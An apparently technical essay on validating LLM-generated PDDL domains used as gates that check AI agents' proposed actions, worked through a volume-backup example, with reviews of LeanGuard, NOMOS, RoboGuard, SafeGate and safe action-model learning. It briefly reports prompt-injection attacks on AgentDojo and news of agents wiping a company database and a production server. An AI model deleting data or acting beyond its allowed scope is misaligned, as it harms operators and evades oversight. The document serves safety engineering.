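Requirements engineering is the branch of software development that works out what a system has to do. Casciani, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) apply its methods to planning domains in *A Requirements Engineering-Driven Methodology for Planning Domain Generation via LLMs*. They derive the domain and the initial state from scenarios and user stories, which are short accounts of what someone wants from the system. They then refine both by checking syntax, stepping through plans and analysing *invariants*, which are conditions that hold in every state the agent can reach. Their agent is a humanoid robot in a room, and one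 constraint limits how much its hands can hold. Expert reviewers and a model judged the domains, and Casciani and colleagues report that the domains were semantically sound.

The method mainly adds a step in which software extracts the domain's invariants and a language model uses them to correct the domain. If every volume starts out present, the earlier condition that every volume is present or backed up is an invariant of the intended storage domain. Without the backup rule, the sequence `detach`, `delete` violates this condition, so it is missing from the extracted list. A reviewer will notice its absence only if they expected it, which is another reason to write the rules down first. If only the delete effect of `write` is missing, the invariant stays on the list, so checking for it does not reveal the error.

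A user story such as "As an operator, I want the agent to remove old volumes so that we pay for less storage" describes something that should be possible, and a domain without the backup rule satisfies it. User stories therefore need counterparts that describe what must never happen, such as an operator looking for last month's data and finding neither the volume nor a copy. These counterparts are easy to turn into negative plans or temporal formulas.

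### A second domain from the same text

Another way to look for omissions is to have someone else write a domain from the same text, without seeing the existing one, and compare the two. Since each writer will invent different predicates, they should agree beforehand only on the names and parameters of the actions. Each test problem then needs two versions of its initial state, one in each writer's vocabulary, but the same plans can be checked against both domains.

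*ALPSBench* includes a suitable procedure, related to HDE but simpler, that tries one plan from each domain in the other. In the benchmark, one domain is the reference, so a generated plan that fails there can count against the generated domain. If neither domain has been approved, a failure shows only that they disagree. Suppose domain B has the backup rule and domain A lacks it. A's plan `detach`, `delete` fails in B at step 2, but B's plan `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete` works in A. Either A is too permissive or B is too restrictive. The reviewer can ask the operators whether the backup rule is correct. If they say it is, A's plan becomes a negative plan that should fail at step 2.

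One plan from each domain can miss a faulty `write` action, so it is better to compare many plans per problem, as HDE does.

Agreement is harder to interpret because the writers may have made the same mistake. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu compared nine models and three methods of generating domains. On average, all three methods produced less accurate preconditions than effects. The two better methods scored about 64 for preconditions and 70 for effects. Tantakoun et al. suggest this is probably because people state effects outright and leave preconditions implicit. In the hardest *ALPSBench* domains, the most common mismatch across all models was that the generated domain allowed too much. These results suggest, but do not prove, that different models omit the same preconditions.

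Suppose, for example, that the text leaves out 20 percent of the safety rules, which neither writer thinks of, and that each writer independently overlooks 10 percent of the rules the text does contain. Each domain then lacks 28 percent of all the rules. Both writers miss the same rule 20.8 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent if all the omissions were independent. Comparing the two domains would reveal nearly all the careless omissions but none of those that came from the text.

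If two domains both accept `detach`, `delete` as a good plan, most likely either the people who operate the system allow it or the text does not mention backups. A third model built from the same text won't show which is true, so someone has to ask those people. If they name a rule that the text lacks, it should be added to the text as well as the domain, because the next version of the domain will probably come from the same document.

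## Releasing a domain that limits what an agent may do

After the operators have answered every question, someone still has to decide whether to release the domain, and how careful that person should be depends on what the domain will control. Some teams use a domain only to help a planner find plans, and an engineer reads each plan and fixes whatever looks wrong before running it. If the backup rule is missing, the engineer gets a bad suggestion but can still correct it. Other teams use the domain as a gate. An agent, often a language model, proposes an action, and a program checks the action's preconditions against the current state, then executes or refuses it. With that rule missing, the program would carry out an agent's proposal to delete the volume.

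In a gate, a permissive error can do more harm than a restrictive one and take longer to notice. If `snapshot` wrongly requires `detached`, the gate blocks the backup of a volume that a machine is using. A job stops, and somebody complains about a specific action on a specific volume, probably the same day. If `delete` lacks `backed-up`, the gate allows the deletion of a volume with no backup as long as the other two preconditions hold. Nobody complains until they need the data. The log then shows only permitted steps, and VAL confirms that they form a valid plan in the released domain, so the loss looks authorised.

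Every wrongly refused action also gives the maintainers a reason to loosen the domain, but wrongly allowed actions seldom draw complaints that would lead them to tighten it. A domain that starts with errors of both kinds will therefore tend to become more permissive in use.

A gate built on a PDDL domain blocks any action the author forgot to define, but it does not check conditions the author forgot to list for a defined action. People who call a gate "default deny" often mean only that it blocks undefined actions.

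### Why a planner leaves out the backup

Without the backup rule, no precondition in the storage domain uses `backed-up`, the only fact that `snapshot` changes. If the goal does not involve backups either, removing a snapshot from a valid plan leaves a shorter valid plan, because every later action still applies and the goal still holds. A shortest plan therefore never contains a snapshot, and neither does a least-cost plan if snapshots have a positive cost.

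An optimal planner will therefore choose the two-step plan without a backup for every volume in every task of this kind, whereas a human operator might take a backup out of habit. A planner that doesn't guarantee the shortest plan may happen to include a snapshot. That is worse in one respect, because the error can stay hidden during testing and appear only when someone installs a better planner.

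Even if snapshots have zero cost, the planner may return a plan without one, because plans with and without a snapshot then have equal cost. Adding the backup to the goal works only if every user remembers to do it, as with the diver's return to the surface.

The risk is greatest when the same domain file is used both to generate plans and to check which actions the agent may take. A planner using a faulty domain will regularly propose the deletion that the check wrongly allows, whereas a language model whose actions are only checked against that domain may rarely propose it.

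### Systems that gate agents and robots

Most recent gates use rule languages other than PDDL, but many of their rules work like preconditions. Several teams have tested gates on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline or a phone company under a written policy.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) writes its rules in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. Its gate allows a tool call only if the call has a permit, meets every requirement that applies and matches no prohibition. The paper proves that the gate's decision always agrees with the formal meaning of the rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn policy sentences into preconditions and prohibitions on tool calls. A program then repairs or discards rules that cannot work as written, and the finished gate runs without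 a language model.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, in which a language model turns a few general rules into temporal formulas about the places and objects the robot has information about. This model is not given the user's request. If the robot's plan breaks a formula, RoboGuard replaces the plan with a safe one. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, in which a language model lists the hazards of a command and matches each to a template. The templates contain preconditions for specific actions, conditions that must always hold and conditions that stop the robot.

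| System | Who wrote the rules | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard (Sankar and colleagues) | a language model drafted 45 rules and people corrected them | τ²-bench, five models | forbidden calls that ran and changed something: at least 33 without the gate, none with it |
| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | people prepared a list of usable conditions, and a language model attached them to tools | τ²-bench, airline and retail | share of state-changing calls that broke the policy: 66.3% to 2.6% (airline), 30.8% to 6.9% (retail) |
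| RoboGuard (Ravichandran and colleagues) | designers wrote three general rules, and a language model made them specific | seven harmful behaviours in simulation, under an attack prepared in advance | harmful requests that succeeded: 92.3% to 2.3% |
| SafeGate (Obi and colleagues) | the researchers wrote the first set of templates | 230 robot commands | authorised 0 of 100 unsafe commands and 77 of 83 safe ones |

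#### What these results measure

LeanGuard's zero shows that the gate enforces its own rules. Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge the executed calls against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7 percent of runs without the gate and 6.5 percent with a version of the gate that explains its refusals, a reduction of only about a third. The judge is not very reliable, and an audit found that it sometimes ignored evidence available to the gate. But the audit also found flagged runs that involved requirements outside the formal rules. Sankar and colleagues state that their proofs do not catch omitted rules.

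The same limit applies to stronger-sounding claims such as "certified". *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of such gates, uses the word to mean safe relative to fixed conditions or under stated statistical assumptions, "not universal semantic safety".

RoboGuard's results depended heavily on the choice of test. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that its plans always satisfy the generated formulas, so every failure in their tests came from a formula that the language model failed to generate properly. Some of these formulas required the model to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. On a real robot, RoboGuard stopped all the attacks, but when Obi and colleagues tested it in 30 hazardous simulated scenarios, it authorised 28. In many of these, the danger came from missing information, such as the unknown contents of a bottle, or from the state of the room after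 the robot had finished. RoboGuard's three general rules, which cover privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas, fit the seven behaviours in the original tests much better than these scenarios.

SafeGate blocked all 30, but its score deserves similar caution because Obi and colleagues supplied both the templates and the benchmark. They write that constraint-based checking "catches what the researcher or engineer thought to check for". Their remedy is to send any hazard without a template to a person, who can then write one, but this helps only if the language model notices the hazard.

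#### How a gate comes to allow too much

The compiler that Yu and colleagues built is good at finding rules that block too much. In the airline domain, 29 of 79 candidate rules had defects that would have kept them from working properly. In retail, a rule that customers must authenticate first would have blocked the tools that authenticate them. Another check replays the finished rules over recorded conversations of an agent without a gate. This check exposed a rule in a trial on the phone company's policy that refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The policy said to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the language model had turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue.

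A missing rule blocks no calls, so this replay cannot reveal one. Yu and colleagues found a related permissive error on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. Some prohibitions depended on an argument, such as a recipient, that the tool did not have, so their conditions were never true and they never blocked anything. In tasks set in a workplace chat system, attacks led to an executed call in 15 of 105 cases. Replacing the inactive prohibition with a broader one stopped all 15, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent.

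The form of a rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. Yu and colleagues point out that a precondition blocks an action until the supporting fact is recorded, whereas a prohibition allows the action if nobody recorded the fact that would trigger it. In the storage domain, `delete` can require `backed-up` to be true or, in the version that tracks unsaved changes, `dirty` to be false. If the monitoring software reports nothing about a volume, the `backed-up` version blocks the deletion and the `dirty` version allows it. It is therefore better for a safety rule to require evidence that an action is safe than to allow the action when no danger has been recorded. LeanGuard goes further and blocks any call if the data for a relevant rule is missing or malformed.

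Where the rule is attached also matters. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares two ways of making an agent complete a verification step before it writes any data. A gate based on the conversation's phase still let 4.4 percent of writes through before verification, about the same as the baseline agent's 4.3 percent. With a precondition on each writing tool, this fell to 0 of 467 writes, and task success stayed close to the baseline. The storage equivalent is to put the backup rule in `delete` itself instead of relying on a workflow that normally takes the snapshot first.

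Some gates are meant to block an action, rather than allow it, when the policy's writer has forgotten a condition. *Sapien* (2026) allows a call only if it and the calls before it form the beginning of a permitted sequence. If the policy permits only `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete`, the gate blocks an agent that starts with `detach`, even if nobody has thought about backups. It also blocks the harmless order `detach`, `snapshot`, `delete` until someone adds it to the policy. FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), allows an action only if its rules permit it and do not deny it. This blocks any action that no rule permits, but a permission written too broadly still lets the wrong deletion through.

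### Learning a domain that errs on the strict side

Safe action model learning applies the strict default to preconditions. It builds the domain from demonstrations, which are records of successful plans that include the full state before and after every action. Stern and Juba introduced the method in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, and Juba and colleagues extended it to action templates with variables. Every action in the demonstrations starts with all possible conditions as preconditions and no effects. Each successful use then adds an effect for every fact that changed and removes the preconditions it contradicts, as for the strictest candidate in a version space. The domain omits actions that appear in no demonstration.

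The main theorem is that the learned domain is safe in Stern and Juba's sense, meaning that it allows only what the real domain allows, with the same results. The method removes a condition from an action's list of preconditions only after the action has succeeded without it, so every real precondition is still in the list. A missed effect does no harm because the value it would set is still among the strict preconditions, as in Aineto and Scala's result on effects.

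In the storage example, suppose every recorded write was to a volume without a backup. The learned `write` then lacks its delete effect, but it also requires `backed-up` to be false. The plan `snapshot`, `write`, `detach`, `delete` therefore fails at the second step, before the agent can delete a volume whose backup is stale. However, the agent also cannot write to any volume that has a backup.

The theorem assumes that the recorded states are complete and correct, and that actions always have the same effects. It also assumes that preconditions are plain lists of conditions that must all hold, and that effects do not depend on the state. The basic version for templates further assumes that no action uses the same object for two of its parameters, which is true in the storage domain because each action has only one parameter. Juba and colleagues give an extended version for other domains,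 but it can produce exponentially many substitute actions.

#### How many demonstrations it takes

A domain can be safe and useless, since one without any actions never allows anything wrong. Juba and colleagues therefore also prove how many demonstrations are enough to make the domain useful. For each action and predicate, count the ways to fill the predicate's arguments with the action's parameters, and let N be the total. It is enough to have

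m ≥ (1/ε) × (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned domain then fails on at most a share ε of the solvable problems. This holds for problems drawn at random from the same source as the demonstrations.

With ε and δ both at 5 percent, the formula gives 324 demonstrations for a small delivery domain with N = 6. The storage domain has four actions and three predicates, and each predicate fits each action in one way, so N is 12 and the formula gives 588 demonstrations, however many volumes there are. The earlier bound by Stern and Juba, which treats each action on each object separately, gives about 1,100 for one volume and about 45,000 for ten.

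In practice, Juba and colleagues needed far fewer. They recovered the exact original of 12 competition domains, 11 from a single demonstration and the twelfth, about parking cars, from two. The demonstrations contained between 1 and 72 recorded actions. But the researchers knew when to stop because they could compare the result with the original. Someone without a reference domain cannot tell whether a leftover precondition is real or the demonstrations merely lacked variety.

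The learned domain makes some solvable problems unsolvable in two ways. The first is by missing actions. In an example from Stern and Juba, a truck picks up a package at location B and delivers it to C. After this one demonstration, the 2017 method has no action for picking up a package at A or C, so it cannot solve any problem that starts with a package there. Templates close this gap because one pickup action then covers every location. The second is by adding surplus preconditions, like the one that keeps the truck from moving unless the package is at a known location. Juba and colleagues do not count the unsolvable problems in their experiments, since they ran each experiment until nothing was missing. The 5 percent in the formula is a bound, and it does not cover kinds of tasks that nobody demonstrated.

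#### Rules that the demonstrators ignore

The guarantee covers what the storage system can execute, so it doesn't ensure that the domain requires a backup before deletion. The learned `delete` requires a backup only if the demonstrators happened to make one before every recorded deletion, and a single recorded deletion without one permanently removes the requirement.

Suppose the operators skip the backup in one deletion out of a hundred, at random, and each demonstration contains one deletion. The domain has a 37 percent chance of keeping the backup rule after 100 demonstrations and a 0.3 percent chance after 588. More demonstrations make the domain more useful but less likely to keep a rule that the system does not enforce.

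The remedy is to remove rule-breaking deletions from the recordings before learning starts. This requires someone who knows the rule, and recordings that include the fact `backed-up`. Strict learning protects well against errors about how the system behaves, so it is attractive where a failed action could do serious harm. With the operators' own rules, it mostly preserves good habits, and it loses a rule once the recordings include someone breaking it.

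### Whether other barriers make domain errors tolerable

A team might object that no sensible company relies on the domain alone. Permissions limit what the agent can access, low-level controllers block impossible or dangerous movements, and a person approves the risky steps. If the domain and an approver each fail to stop one harmful action in 20, and their failures are independent, one in 400 gets past both.

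The objection is right for some preconditions. If `delete` lacks the precondition `detached`, the storage system rejects the request to delete an attached volume, and the agent loses a little time. A reviewer can reasonably spend less effort on conditions like this. But the refinement loop has usually found those errors already. Suppose a generated domain lacks 20 preconditions, and the storage system enforces 16 of them. Before testing, the system would stop 80 percent of these errors. If testing against the same system then finds and corrects all 16, the system will stop none of the remaining four. Better tests therefore leave fewer errors for the system to stop later. The same is true of a robot's controller if the loop tested against it.

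Access rights are usually too coarse to enforce the backup rule. They specify who may delete volumes but seldom take into account whether a particular volume has a backup, and an agent that retires volumes needs the right to delete them. Withholding rights does work, but it also blocks legitimate tasks. In another test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not write it. Attacks that instructed the agent directly succeeded 5.9 percent of the time instead of 57.9 percent, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. Only the phone company's tasks, which rarely require writing data, were unaffected. Few companies will accept such a loss for long, so they grant broader rights. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes what can happen when an unsupervised agent has access to a production server.

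Human approval helps if the approver sees the request before it runs and knows a rule that the domain lacks. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in once the deletion had started. The article names the wrong company as the tool's operator, so its other details may be wrong too. Even with enough time, an approver who is shown the steps `detach` and `delete` and told that the validator accepted them will see nothing wrong unless they think of backups themselves.

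An approval can also remain in force after the situation it was meant for has changed. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the exact call and the current state, and accepts it only once. With the same design, permission to delete volume A would not cover deleting volume B, or deleting A if someone has written to it since the approval.

Barriers fail together with the domain when they depend on the same source. If a language model writes both the domain and the gate's rules from a text that does not mention backups, both will probably lack the backup rule. If the monitoring software marks a volume as backed up whenever any snapshot exists, the domain, the gate and the approver's screen all show a stale backup as current. Sankar and colleagues' guarantee depends on the gate receiving accurate information and on every consequential call passing through it. Ravichandran and colleagues likewise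 note that RoboGuard needs an accurate map of the robot's surroundings.

If the storage system keeps deleted volumes for 30 days, operators can restore a volume after the first complaint, even if nobody knew about the rule missing from the domain. The agent must not have permission to purge those volumes. Operators have no similar way to undo an injury caused by a robot.

A team can test the objection by checking whether anything besides the domain would stop a forbidden deletion. Someone switches off the domain's own check, runs `detach` and `delete` through the complete system on a disposable volume without a backup, and notes which barrier stops the deletion. If none does, the domain is the only protection against deleting volumes that have no backup, and an omission in it is not tolerable.

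### A release record

A release record sets out the evidence that a domain is not just runnable but proven, the top level on the scale that Bercher and colleagues use. The person who signs it can then see which parts rest on tests and which on judgment. For the storage domain, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and use | the file that the operators approved, for use as a gate and with a planner |
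| Rules traced | "Never delete a volume without a current backup": named by the operators; `delete` requires `backed-up`, `snapshot` adds it, `write` deletes it |
| Conditions never exercised | `present` in `write`, because no test starts with a volume that is absent but not detached |
| Effects never exercised | none found, after comparing full states for all four actions |
| Preconditions weakened | `snapshot` no longer requires `detached`; the operators confirmed that they back up volumes in use |
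| Negative tests run | `detach`, `delete` fails at step 2; `snapshot`, `write`, `detach`, `delete` fails at step 4; deleting volume B after a snapshot of volume A fails at the deletion |
| Other barriers | deletion while attached: the storage system refuses; deletion without a backup: none |
| Untested cases | the gate refuses the deletion and asks an operator |

Blank entries are ambiguous, so the record should distinguish "none found" from "not checked". The entry on weakened preconditions should include changes made in response to a complaint. If a language model reviewed the domain, its approval should go in a separate note and should not replace any entry.

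The last entry needs the most thought, because no suite covers every state. The gate can allow and log untested cases of an action that only reads data, but it should refuse or ask a person if nobody can undo the action. The strict learning method is a simple way to recognise an untested case. For each action, a script collects the conditions that held every time the action succeeded in an approved test. At run time, the gate checks the domain's preconditions first and then this longer list. If the action meets the preconditions but not every condition on the list, the gate asks a person.

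Suppose that `delete` lacks its backup rule, but every approved test deletes only volumes with a backup. The domain allows the agent to delete a volume without a backup, but the list contains `backed-up`, so the gate prompts an operator first. This catches an unwritten rule, provided that the gate tracks the relevant fact and the tests followed good practice. The gate will also flag harmless differences, possibly many if there are hundreds of facts, so it makes sense to start with the few actions that destroy something. When an operator accepts a case, this loosens the gate, so the record should list the decision with a name and a reason, like any other weakened precondition.

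The record should also state what would make it out of date. Adding an action such as `resize`, changing the written policy or updating the storage system can make an entry wrong even if the existing PDDL stays the same. Whoever makes such a change should have to recheck the affected entries before the gate goes back into use.
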